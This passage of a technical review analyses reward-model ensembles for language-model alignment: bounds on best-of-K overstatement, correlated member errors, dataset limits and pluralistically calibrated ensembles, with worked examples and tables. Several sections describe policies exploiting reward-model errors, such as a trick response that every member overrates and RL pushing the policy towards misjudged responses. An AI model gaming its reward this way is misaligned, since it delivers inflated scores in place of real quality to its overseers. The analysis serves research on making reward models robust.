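With error-free scores, the chosen response would have a quality of 2.07. Going from one member to an unlimited number halves the amount by which the score overstates the chosen response's quality, but raises its true quality by only a fifth.

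Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound on the overstatement that doesn't require an exact bell curve. Let zₖ be the ensemble's mean error on candidate k. They assume that for every number t the average of e^(t·zₖ) is at most e^(t²v/2), which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. Then

e^(t·E[max z]) ≤ E[e^(t·max z)] ≤ Σ E[e^(t·zₖ)] ≤ K·e^(t²v/2).

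The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is smaller than their sum. The third uses the assumption. Taking logarithms and dividing by a positive t gives E[max z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2. This is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals

√(2v log K).

The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates, so the same bound limits the average overstatement, apart from any error shared by all responses to the prompt. The loss of true quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice that bound, because a worse response can win only if its error exceeds the best candidate's error by at least the difference in quality. The bound holds even if the candidates' errors depend on each other.

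When errors are normally distributed, v equals σ²/J_eff, so an ensemble can search K^(J_eff) candidates before its bound reaches that of a single member searching K. If the single member searches 32 candidates, an ensemble with ρ = 0.4 can search at most about 5,800 before reaching the same bound, however many members it has. Ten independent members could search about 10¹⁵.

The bound is loose, however. Across the 120 combinations of J, K and ρ in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bound also applies to searches that adapt to earlier scores only if the errors remain equally well behaved after each adaptation. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the members score inaccurately.

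### Two audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested these ideas on five public reward models. Three were versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other two started from Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths problems, and the researchers used 120 of the problems for the final test. True quality was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the evaluation didn't depend on another reward model.

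All 31 possible ensembles of one to five members were evaluated, and the results were averaged for each size. This separates the effect of ensemble size from the effect of which member was added, which was not possible in Coste and colleagues' comparison.

Using all five members instead of one raised the share of problems on which best-of-32 chose a correct answer by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement by 0.107 points (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The gain in correct answers could therefore be close to zero, but the fall in overstatement is well established.

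The rule for combining the scores made little difference to quality. The plain mean selected a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 problems. The minimum, the penalised mean and a weighting based on the members' error covariances each got one more problem right, or 10.8%. The single member that had looked best in advance reached 7.5%, and its scores overstated quality by 0.104 points more than the mean did. Only the covariance weighting overstated quality no more than the mean, and its small advantage could be chance.

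This audit covered only one task, and one small model wrote all the answers. Only 3% of those answers were correct. For about 63% of the test problems, none of the 32 answers was correct, so no reward model could have picked a correct one.

An earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number of members directly. It used ensembles of one, two and four of the same reward models, two small models to write the responses, and 200 test prompts. With four members, two of them versions of DeBERTa, the effective number was 1.56 for one response-writing model and 1.49 for the other. These figures imply that the effective number would level off at about 1.9 and 1.8, respectively, if members of the same kind were added indefinitely.

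The audit also showed that, as expected, going from one member to four reduced the overstatement (by 33% and 46%) more than it reduced the loss of quality compared with the best candidate (by 10% and 16%). The audit had only one ensemble of four, so the effect of size can't be separated from the choice of members. The researchers gave no margin of error for the effective number, and they used another reward model's scores as the true quality. Random errors in those scores look like errors that all members share, which would make the effective number seem too low.

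### Where the formula misleads

The formula for the effective number assumes equally good members. If a new member is much worse than the others, averaging can increase the error even when the correlation is moderate. Suppose one member has error variance 1, another has error variance 4, and their errors correlate at 0.4. The variance of their mean is (1 + 4 + 1.6)/4 = 1.65, so the first member does better alone. The best weights would give the second member 6% of the total and reduce the variance only to 0.99. Wang and colleagues give a general rule for the best weights in their setting, which is to multiply the inverse of the covariance matrix by the members' average scores for the correct answer. A developer has to estimate these quantities, and errors in the estimates can cancel the small gain.

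A lower correlation does not even guarantee fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates p₁ and p₂, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the two will accept the same false claim 4.6% of the time. Replacing one of them with a model that accepts 20% of false claims raises that rate to 5.6%, even though the correlation falls to 0.3.

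Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a claim was true from the internal activations of 15 language models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

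Chen found similar results for voting. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 language models, the majority vote's accuracy averaged ten percentage points below that of the trio's best member on a hard test and two points below on an easier one. Lower correlation did help when Chen chose models of similar accuracy. Three different models, whose errors correlated at 0.42, beat three samples from the best single model, whose errors correlated at 0.80, by an average of 2.7 points.

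When correlations differ between pairs, the average correlation does not predict what the next member will add. Suppose an ensemble has two families of five members each, with correlations of 0.8 within a family and 0.2 between families. The variance of the mean is 0.520. Adding an eleventh member from either family barely changes it, to 0.521, while adding one from a third family, correlated at 0.2 with all the others, lowers it to 0.471. The first ten members would suggest a limit of 2.1 effective members, but that limit only applies if new members come from the same two families. Turkmen and colleagues found differences of this kind on the medical questions, with correlations of about 0.7–0.8 within model families and 0.4–0.5 between them.

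The formula is least informative about rare failures that all members share. Chen proves that for three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. In a pool of 67 models, all were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A bell-curve model fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The gap grew with the size of the pool, from none for two models to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67.

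Chen concludes that Turkmen and colleagues' error floor is too optimistic, but Turkmen and colleagues found that the bell-curve model closely matched how often their 12 models failed together. These findings may be compatible, since Turkmen and colleagues used a smaller pool and a model has a 50% chance of guessing a true-or-false question correctly. Answer format clearly matters, since Chen found that no question among 130 multiple-choice science questions defeated every model, but when 79 of them were asked without answer options, every model failed on ten. These counts are small, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

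For best-of-K, one shared failure of this kind can matter more than all the ordinary errors combined. Suppose the ten-member ensemble has an error variance of 0.46 and, as in the earlier example, one response in a thousand contains a trick that makes every member overrate it by six points. This raises the variance only to about 0.50, and the effective number of members hardly changes. But best-of-1,000 will still return such a response more often than not. Afrin and Shihab's bound still holds in this case only if v is large enough to cover the trick, and measuring the variance on ordinary responses doesn't establish that it is.

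## How does the preference dataset limit what members can learn?

The formulas for correlated members show how much shared error matters but not where it comes from. Shared error in reward models has three main sources, two of them in the preference dataset. A fourth source of error, the training seed, differs between members.

### Four sources of error

| Source | Example | Effect of more seeds | What can reduce it |
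|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | One member happens to start with a high weight on politeness | Variance falls to 1/J | More members |
| Finite sample | In the few tax questions in the dataset, the longer answer happened to be the better one | None | More comparisons |
| Base model | The base model barely registers arithmetic slips | None | A different base model |
| Systematic label bias | Annotators favour confident answers, right or wrong | None | Labels from a different process |

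In the earlier notation, the shared error b now has three parts:

rⱼ = q + b_label + b_base + b_sample + eⱼ.

More comparisons from the same annotators reduce b_sample but leave b_label alone, because the new labels repeat the old habit.

*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) gives the variance of the average of J networks trained on the same data as σ²_sample + σ²_seed/J. This is the variance formula for correlated members, where the finite sample causes the shared part.

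The parts are not quite separate, since a seed can matter more with one dataset than with another. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, add a term for this. If a developer trains S seeds on each of D independent datasets and averages all the models, the expected squared error is

B + V_seed/S + V_data/D + V_both/(S·D).

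V_both is the variance due to the interaction between seed and dataset, and B is the part that neither kind of averaging changes. In a reward model, B would include base-model error and label bias.

Suppose B is 0.1, V_seed 0.2, V_data 0.3 and V_both 0.4, so that a single model has an error of 1. Training with 25 seeds on one dataset reduces the error to 0.42, and an unlimited number of seeds would reduce it to 0.40. Training with five seeds on each of five datasets, also 25 models, reduces it to 0.22. But the four additional datasets must each be new and as large as the first, so this plan needs five times as many labels.

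### The infinite ensemble is one fixed predictor

With the data and the base model fixed, the average score over members trained with different seeds approaches the fixed value q + b_label + b_base + b_sample as members are added. Two developers who each trained thousands of members on the same dataset and base model would therefore get nearly the same scores, including the same mistakes.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) identifies this fixed predictor for simple networks with random features, where only the last layer learns. If each network has more features than training examples and is trained without regularisation, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network trained on the same data. A finite ensemble comes close to a single network with the same total number of parameters.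 This resembles the result on Reddit summaries, where five reward models with 770 million parameters each did no better than one with 3 billion. Networks that learn their own features can behave differently, and in some image experiments an ensemble clearly beat one large network.

How soon an ensemble approaches its limit depends on how much its members' predictions vary because of their random seeds. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured this variation on three image tasks and one text task. They made many reweighted versions of each training set and trained a group of networks with different seeds on each version. Differences within a group come from the seed, and differences between the groups' average predictions come from the data.

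| Task | Training examples | Data part as a share of seed part | Members needed before the data part is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 50,000 | 11% | 10 |
| ImageNet (photos) | 1.28 million | 30% | 4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 120,000 | 37% | 3 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 66% | 2 |

The last column is calculated from their results. The calculation treats the seed and data parts as variances, which is approximately right for large datasets, and divides the seed part by the number of members. Jain and Bates conclude that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. By this calculation, that is true only for the first few members, after which collecting more data helps more. The news task is the closest to reward modelling because it fine-tunes a pretrained language model. On that task, the data part is already larger than the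 seed part with three members.

None of these tasks involved preferences. The method also cannot detect errors that come from the base model or from systematic label bias, because those errors are the same in every group. The shared part of a reward model's error could therefore be considerably larger.

Members that share a dataset and base model can still give different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, all trained on the same public preference dataset. Their scores differ even though each head has only 2,048 trainable weights. The paper attributes the differences to limited data and randomness in training.

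### Resampling adds no new facts

A developer with one dataset might try to imitate several by resampling it. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws as many comparisons as the dataset contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.

Suppose 100 people compare a long answer with a short one and 58 choose the long one, although the whole population is evenly split. In bootstrap samples of these votes, the long answer's share typically varies by about five points, but its average over many samples is still 58%. Resampling shows how uncertain the estimate is but doesn't move it closer to 50%.

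If a procedure depends on people's preferences only through a dataset, its output cannot contain more information about those preferences than the dataset does (the data-processing inequality). This limit applies to shuffling, resampling and training with new seeds, but using a different base model can add information because its pretraining text can contain other evidence of what people like.

The inequality limits how much information exists but doesn't determine how much of it a particular model can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Reordering or transforming the same data can help a learner with limited computing power get more out of them. An ensemble can likewise use a dataset better than a single member does, and resampling may help if it leads members to rely on different parts of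 the evidence.

Bootstrapping, like training on smaller subsets, can produce weaker members. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) warns of this because each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Five bootstrap members together cover about 99.3% of the comparisons, whereas each member of a seed ensemble trains on all of them.

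Sluijterman and colleagues instead use simulated data to estimate σ²_sample. They repeat the last part of each network's training with new target values drawn from the network's own predictions, then estimate σ²_sample from the resulting changes. This gives the predictions a more realistic margin of error but leaves their accuracy unchanged, because the original ensemble still makes them.

### How the number of comparisons bounds the gain

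Aouad and colleagues use the information argument to bound how much a policy can improve. In their theoretical model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected reward stays at μ. The most a policy can do is to find the best of the 2pM responses, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. A limit κ on the KL divergence from the original policy caps the gain in a similar way. Together, these give

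gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{κ, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound holds however a developer turns the comparisons into scores, so it covers an ensemble of any size. Suppose p is 1% and κ is large. Then 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3σ, and 300,000 allow at most 4.2σ. Doubling that to 600,000 would raise the bound by only 4%.

The proof also shows that repeating responses lowers the bound, which depends on the number of different responses in the dataset. That number is at most 2M. If 300,000 comparisons involve just 1,000 different responses, the bound drops to 2.2σ, slightly less than for 600 comparisons of 1,200 different responses.

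These figures should not be taken as predictions for real systems, because the theoretical model assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, while a real reward model generalises to new text. The evidence for the shape of the curve is stronger. In the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons, the √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best attainable gain for the smallest reward model, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain log M curve explained 99.0%, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models. The curve also kept its shape when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. All these tests used single reward models, so they do not show how much closer an ensemble would come to the bound.

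### When members learn different features

The information argument explains why an ensemble cannot learn more than its data contain, but not why changing only the seed should help at all. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proposed an explanation based on what they call multi-view data, in which several separate features each predict the label. For example, a photograph of a car may show headlights, wheels and windows, and any one of them is enough to recognise the car.

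Their basic example has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class are present in 80% of examples, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Early in training, a network learns one feature for each class, and its random starting weights determine which. This is enough to classify 90% of the examples correctly. Those examples then have almost no further influence on training, and the remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the other features, so it memorises those few examples by their incidental details. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

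A second network trained from a different seed may learn the other feature. The average of several networks then responds to both features and classifies nearly all new examples correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for two-layer networks, with many classes and two features per class. If a small proportion μ of the examples have only one strong feature, a single network gets about μ/2 of new examples wrong. An ensemble gets at most μ/1000 wrong, and the number of members it needs grows slowly with the number of classes. A single network can also reach this accuracy through distillation, which trains it to imitate the ensemble's outputs.

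They then tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Ten ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7% accuracy, and their ensemble reached 76.9%. The standard deviation between the ten was only 0.4 points, so the gain did not come from compensating for a few bad networks. It did not come from size either, since training all ten together as one large network gave 68.9%. A single network trained to imitate the ensemble reached 73.7%, which suggests that one network can represent more features than it learns from the labels alone.

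In another experiment, researchers trained networks on some of the output channels of an existing network's middle layer. For networks of one size, using an eighth of the channels reduced the accuracy of single networks from 76.1% to 69.2%, but that of ensembles only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Different channels apparently contained enough information to classify many of the same pictures.

Ensembles gave no consistent benefit on artificial data made of random numbers, which lacks this structure, even though the individual networks varied more in accuracy there than on the photographs. Different seeds can therefore produce different members without improving the ensemble.

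In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) question part of the theory. If a network that imitates another adds its own features to those it copies, repeating the process should keep improving accuracy. In one test on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.80% in the first round but fell to 95.58% in the second. In another, with artificially varied training pictures, it rose in all three rounds, from 97.15% to 97.44%. These results weaken the theory's account of distillation but do not contradict its account of ensembles. In the same study, ensembles consistently beat the single networks that imitated them.

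It is a conjecture that the theory applies to preference data, but one part of the mechanism does carry over. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair that a reward model already ranks correctly by three points has about a tenth as much influence on training as a tied pair. If clear structure and factual accuracy usually go together, a reward model that has learned to recognise good answers by their structure might therefore learn little about their accuracy.

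But the theory relies on random starting weights throughout the network, while reward models fine-tuned from one base model start out almost identical, so they may all learn the same feature first. This would fit the finding that new pretraining runs improved ensembles more than new fine-tuning seeds did, though other explanations are possible. Preference labels are also much noisier than image categories, and no single feature of a response guarantees that people will prefer it.

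### An illustration of coverage

A simple calculation shows how the number of features could determine where the gains level off. It is an illustration, not a model fitted to reward-model data. Suppose that m features each predict preferences, and that every member learns exactly one of them, chosen at random. One member misses a particular feature with probability 1 − 1/m, and J members all miss it with probability (1 − 1/m)^J. On average, the ensemble therefore covers

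m(1 − (1 − 1/m)^J)

features.

| Features in the data (m) | 1 member | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.95 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 18.5 |

An eleventh member adds an average of 0.02 features when the dataset illustrates three features, and 0.6 when it illustrates 20. Even a dataset of a million comparisons belongs in one of the upper rows if the comparisons keep illustrating the same few features.

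When some features are easier to learn than others, adding members can bring little gain even though much of the signal remains unused. Suppose there are three features, and each member has a 90% chance of learning the easiest and a 5% chance of learning each of the others. Ten members then cover only 1.8 features on average, and an eleventh adds 0.06.

An ensemble that covers a feature can still be inaccurate. If one member in ten has learned the feature, that member has a tenth of the weight in the mean, and the other nine can easily outweigh it.

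A search found no study that varied the number of independent features in the preference data and the size of the ensemble together. Allen-Zhu and Li compared data with and without multiple views, but did not vary both quantities.

### Features that always occur together

The coverage calculation assumes that a member can learn each feature separately from the data. This assumption fails if two features always occur together. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game used to train artificial players. The coin is always on the right, so a player that has learned to run to the right looks exactly like one that has learned to get the coin.

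The same can happen with length and helpfulness. Suppose a reward model scores a response as

a · helpfulness + c · length,

and that in every training pair one response is ahead of the other by the same amount on both. The difference between their scores then depends only on the sum a + c. The data can determine this sum, but not how to divide it between the two features.

Each training step changes a and c by the same amount, so the gap between them stays where the seed set it. If the starting values are symmetric around zero, the average over many seeds has a = c. The infinite ensemble therefore weights helpfulness and length equally, even if people care about only one of them.

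Suppose the sum is 1, so that a and c are both 0.5. A padded answer that is one unit less helpful and three units longer than a concise one then scores one point higher (−0.5 + 1.5). Members may disagree about the padded answer if their seeds led to different splits of the sum, but members with similar starting values would not. A penalty for disagreement could use any disagreement as a warning, but it would not reveal which feature people care about.

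A reward inferred from comparisons is "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that policies trained on a wrongly inferred reward left the range of the training data and scored high on the learned reward but low on the true one. Irrelevant features and noisy labels made the problem worse.

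In most real datasets, two features coincide often but not always. If length and helpfulness favor the same response in 950 of 1,000 pairs, only the other 50 pairs provide evidence for telling them apart. Every member trained on the full dataset has the same 50 pairs, so adding members adds no evidence. Giving those pairs more weight can help members distinguish the two features.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a systematic way to reweight the training pairs for a reward model trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. The model had learned surface cues that predict the chosen response in that dataset. The method estimates how giving more weight to each pair would change the model's errors on different parts of the RM-Bench test, calculates weights that should push those errors in a desired direction, and retrains the model. This requires no new comparisons, but the desired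 direction is information about what people want, and it comes from outside the preference data. Reweighting also cannot separate two features that coincide in every pair.

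## Do ensembles built to represent human disagreement saturate too?

In ensembles built to represent people who disagree, the differences between members are intended rather than errors to average out. These ensembles also show diminishing returns, partly for a reason unrelated to redundant data.

### Matching the share of votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a target for such an ensemble in which its members split over two answers in the same proportion as people do. Suppose 70% of people prefer a detailed answer to a short one. A single reward model has to rank one answer above the other, so it matches either the 70% or the 30%. An ensemble can match the whole population if members with 70% of the total weight rank the detailed answer higher. These could be seven of ten equally weighted members, or a single member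 with a weight of 0.7 in an ensemble of two.

Let p* be the share of people who prefer response y₁ to y₂, and let p̂ be the total weight of the members that score y₁ higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the original policy. In the example, a single model that sides with the majority has a squared error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two equal members that disagree have an error of only (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

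The ensemble has to use the same weights for every pair. Two members with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can exactly match a pair on which people split 70 to 30, but they can only produce shares of 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%, so they cannot match a pair on which people split 55 to 45. More members allow finer shares.

### How many members are enough

Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/ε members are enough for an error of ε. The proof picks k people at random and gives each a reward function that ranks all responses exactly as that person does. The share of these k people who prefer y₁ varies around p* with variance p*(1 − p*)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). The average error over all possible groups of k people is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one group must do as well as the average. So

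k = ⌈1/(4ε)⌉

members suffice. A typical gap of ten percentage points (ε = 0.01) takes at most 25 members, and a gap of five points takes at most 100. Opinion polls work for the same reason, since the sample they need hardly depends on the size of the country.

Returns diminish here even though the members are perfect copies of real people. Going from five members to ten lowers the bound by 0.025, but going from ten to fifteen lowers it by only 0.008. The bound still keeps falling towards zero, whereas the error of correlated members levels off at ρσ². Poor data would create a similar error floor. If the preference data contain no evidence that some people care about tone, no member learns this, and the ensemble stays wrong on pairs where tone determines the preference.

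The theorem gives an upper limit on the number of members, and some populations need far fewer. If people fall into two camps that each agree on everything, two weighted members are enough. For a single prompt with m responses, there is always a perfectly calibrated ensemble with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, or seven for four responses. However, Halpern and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can always find one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

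They also ask whether calibration requires members with extreme views. They call a member an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a randomly chosen person exceeds β times the best possible single reward function's rate by more than (β + 1)√ε. Outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and removing them does limited damage to calibration. This guarantee is weak when people are divided. If an average of 74% of people side with the majority on each pair, even the best reward function disagrees with people 26% of the time. No member can count as an outlier once β reaches 3.85, and for any smaller β, outliers can hold more than a third of the weight under the theorem.

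### Fitting each member to the remaining error

Since an exact solution is out of reach, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one member at a time:

1. For each pair, record the share of annotators who chose y₁, instead of only the majority's choice.
2. Fine-tune a reward model so that σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) comes as close as possible to that share, measured by squared error.
3. Calculate what the ensemble still gets wrong, which is the recorded share minus the total weight of the members that prefer y₁.
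4. Fine-tune a new model, from the same starting checkpoint, to make its own σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) as close as possible to this remaining error.
5. Add the new model, leave the older ones as they are, and reset all the weights to minimise the error on the training data. Then return to step 3.

The process stops at a chosen number of members or when the error on validation data stops falling. In the 70/30 example, if the first member prefers the detailed answer, the ensemble gives that answer 100% and the error is −0.3. This error pushes the second member towards the short answer, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would then remove the error on that pair.

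### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues used four datasets in which several annotators had judged the same pair. On each, they trained eight ensemble members from Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority | Average rank correlation between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.15 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.20 |
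| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.26 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.40 |

The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, not from people. The last column averages the published correlations for all pairs of members.

The best possible deterministic model always sides with the majority, so its squared error on a pair with vote share p is the smaller of p² and (1 − p)². On prompts held out from training, ensembles needed only two to four members to beat this error on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off around six members.

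The limit applies only if a single model's output is counted as an all-or-nothing vote. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% preference, so one ordinary reward model trained on vote shares could also predict those shares. The stronger argument for the ensemble is that it supplies several reward functions, each of which can train its own policy, which a single model could not do.

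Even an ensemble that has learned nothing can beat the limit. A reward model and its exact opposite, weighted equally, predict 50% for every pair, so their squared error on a pair with majority share p is (p − 0.5)². Subtracting the deterministic model's error, (1 − p)², leaves p − 0.75, so this ensemble beats the limit on any dataset where the majority share averages less than 75%. If the held-out pairs resemble the full datasets, it would beat the limit by 0.12 on MultiPref and by 0.01 on HelpSteer2, narrowly miss it on PersonalLLM, and miss it by 0.09 on the Reddit summaries. The Reddit result is therefore the best evidence that the members learned where people disagree.

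### Do similar members mean redundant data?

To check that the members differed, Halpern and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and had every member rank them. They compared the rankings by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The correlation averaged 0.40 on the Reddit summaries, which means that two members on average put about 70% of response pairs in the same order. On MultiPref they agreed on about 58% of pairs.

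Redundant data could explain why the Reddit dataset's ensemble members were the most alike, since the dataset is the smallest of the four and covers a single task. But agreement among the annotators could also explain it, because members that represent people who mostly agree should mostly agree too. Ranking the four datasets by the correlation between members gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the annotators' majority.

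The high correlation is weak evidence of redundancy because there are other explanations for it. The Reddit members started from a checkpoint that had already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so they had more in common from the outset. They also ranked summaries, while the other three ensembles ranked answers to prompts about values and controversial topics.

Low correlations don't prove useful variety either, because training pushes new members away from old ones. When everyone agrees on a pair and the current members rank it correctly, the remaining error is zero. If the two responses appear in random order, the formula in step 4 then pulls the new member towards scoring them equally. On MultiPref, the second member correlated negatively with six of the other seven. It may represent a real minority, or it may only offset the other members' votes.

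On MultiPref, the fifth, seventh and eighth members correlated with each other at 0.60 to 0.69, far above the average of 0.15. The seventh and eighth, the last two added, therefore largely repeated the fifth, which is consistent with the small gains beyond six members.

### How few votes per pair hide progress

The true share p* is unknown, so researchers estimate it from a few annotators' votes. Halpern and colleagues show that with n votes per pair, the measured error is on average the true error plus the average of p*(1 − p*)/n. For a 70/30 pair with four votes, this adds 0.0525, even for a perfect ensemble. Four annotators drawn from that population would all choose the detailed answer 24% of the time, making the pair look uncontroversial.

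The extra term is the same for every ensemble, so it changes the shape of the curve but not which ensemble has the lowest expected error. If each of the k members perfectly copied a randomly chosen person, the measured error on a 70/30 pair would be 0.21 × (1/k + 1/n).

| Members | True error | Measured error with four votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
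| 6 | 0.035 | 0.088 |
| 8 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.053 |

Going from six members to eight reduces the true error by a quarter but the measured error by only a tenth, so even ideal members should produce a curve that tapers off around six. Trained members could behave differently because the procedure picks each one to correct the others, but it also fits them to chance results in the votes.

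Larger ensembles also need more training pairs. Halpern and colleagues bound the gap between an ensemble's error on the training pairs and its expected error on new ones. To keep this bound constant, the number of pairs has to grow slightly faster than the number of members. The bound is too loose to be useful for datasets of this size. With eight members and 9,413 pairs, it is about 1.4 even for very simple reward functions (VC dimension 10), although squared error cannot exceed 1.

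### Different populations with the same votes

More annotators would make the vote shares more accurate, but even exact shares fit many different populations. Suppose people split evenly between long and short answers, and also between formal and casual ones. Half might want long, formal answers and half short, casual ones, or half might want long, casual answers and half short, formal ones. If each comparison varies only length or only formality, both populations produce the same votes. An ensemble can therefore match the votes perfectly with members that resemble nobody in the population. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any ensemble that matches the shares, without trying to reconstruct the real groups.

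Vote shares also don't show how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of readers. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet if readers vote according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of votes against either alternative, so standard training on the pooled votes favours it.

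Shirali and colleagues show that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous votes, but that an approximate correction is possible if each label is paired with another from the same person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes a similar result. With one comparison per annotator, an indifferent population looks the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population.

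A split vote may not reflect any lasting disagreement. If three people each choose by tossing a coin, the majority averages 75% of the votes, and with four people it averages 69%. The average majority in HelpSteer2 is 74%, with three to five annotators per pair. That average is consistent with random choice but doesn't prove it.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly which explanations a forced choice between two responses leaves open. Count a vote for one response as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, and let μ be the average. Let α be the share of judgements that would have been ties or abstentions if the form had allowed them, and assume that annotators settle these by a fair coin toss. Let τ measure lasting disagreement, as the variance between people's own average votes. The data determine μ, but they fit every combination with

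α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For a 70/30 vote, μ is 0.4, so α can be as high as 0.6. If α is 0.6, 40% of people prefer the detailed answer, the other 60% have no preference and choose at random, and nobody prefers the short answer. A pairwise calibrated ensemble would still give 30% of its weight to members that prefer the short answer.

Saravanan and colleagues show that two changes to data collection would reveal α and τ. Letting annotators abstain reveals α. Asking the same annotator twice reveals τ, because τ/2 is exactly the rate at which two different annotators disagree minus the rate at which one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer. If annotators have lasting preferences that split 70/30, two of them disagree 42% of the time and none contradicts their earlier answer. If the 70/30 split came from noise alone, both rates would be 42%.

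The evidence for this approach comes only from simulations built to match the theory. The calculation also assumes that the two answers from one annotator are independent. An annotator who remembers the earlier answer and repeats it would make noise look like a lasting preference.

### One member for each annotator

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can train a separate ensemble member for each annotator instead of inferring viewpoints from vote shares. Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, tested this on four datasets of offensive or abusive language. They used text classifiers rather than reward models, but the problem of representing annotators who disagree is the same. They also tested a version in which each training text received the label of a randomly chosen annotator.

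The table shows the sum of the absolute differences between each ensemble's predicted label shares and the annotators' actual shares (lower is better). The number of labels per annotator is calculated from the size of each training set.

| Dataset | Annotators | Training labels per annotator | Distance, random annotator | Distance, one member per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse | 8 | 600 to 2,100 | 0.185 | 0.155 |
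| HS-Brexit | 6 | 784 | 0.271 | 0.237 |
| ArMIS | 3 | 657 | 0.537 | 0.559 |
| MD-Agreement | 670 | about 49 | 0.365 | 0.403 |
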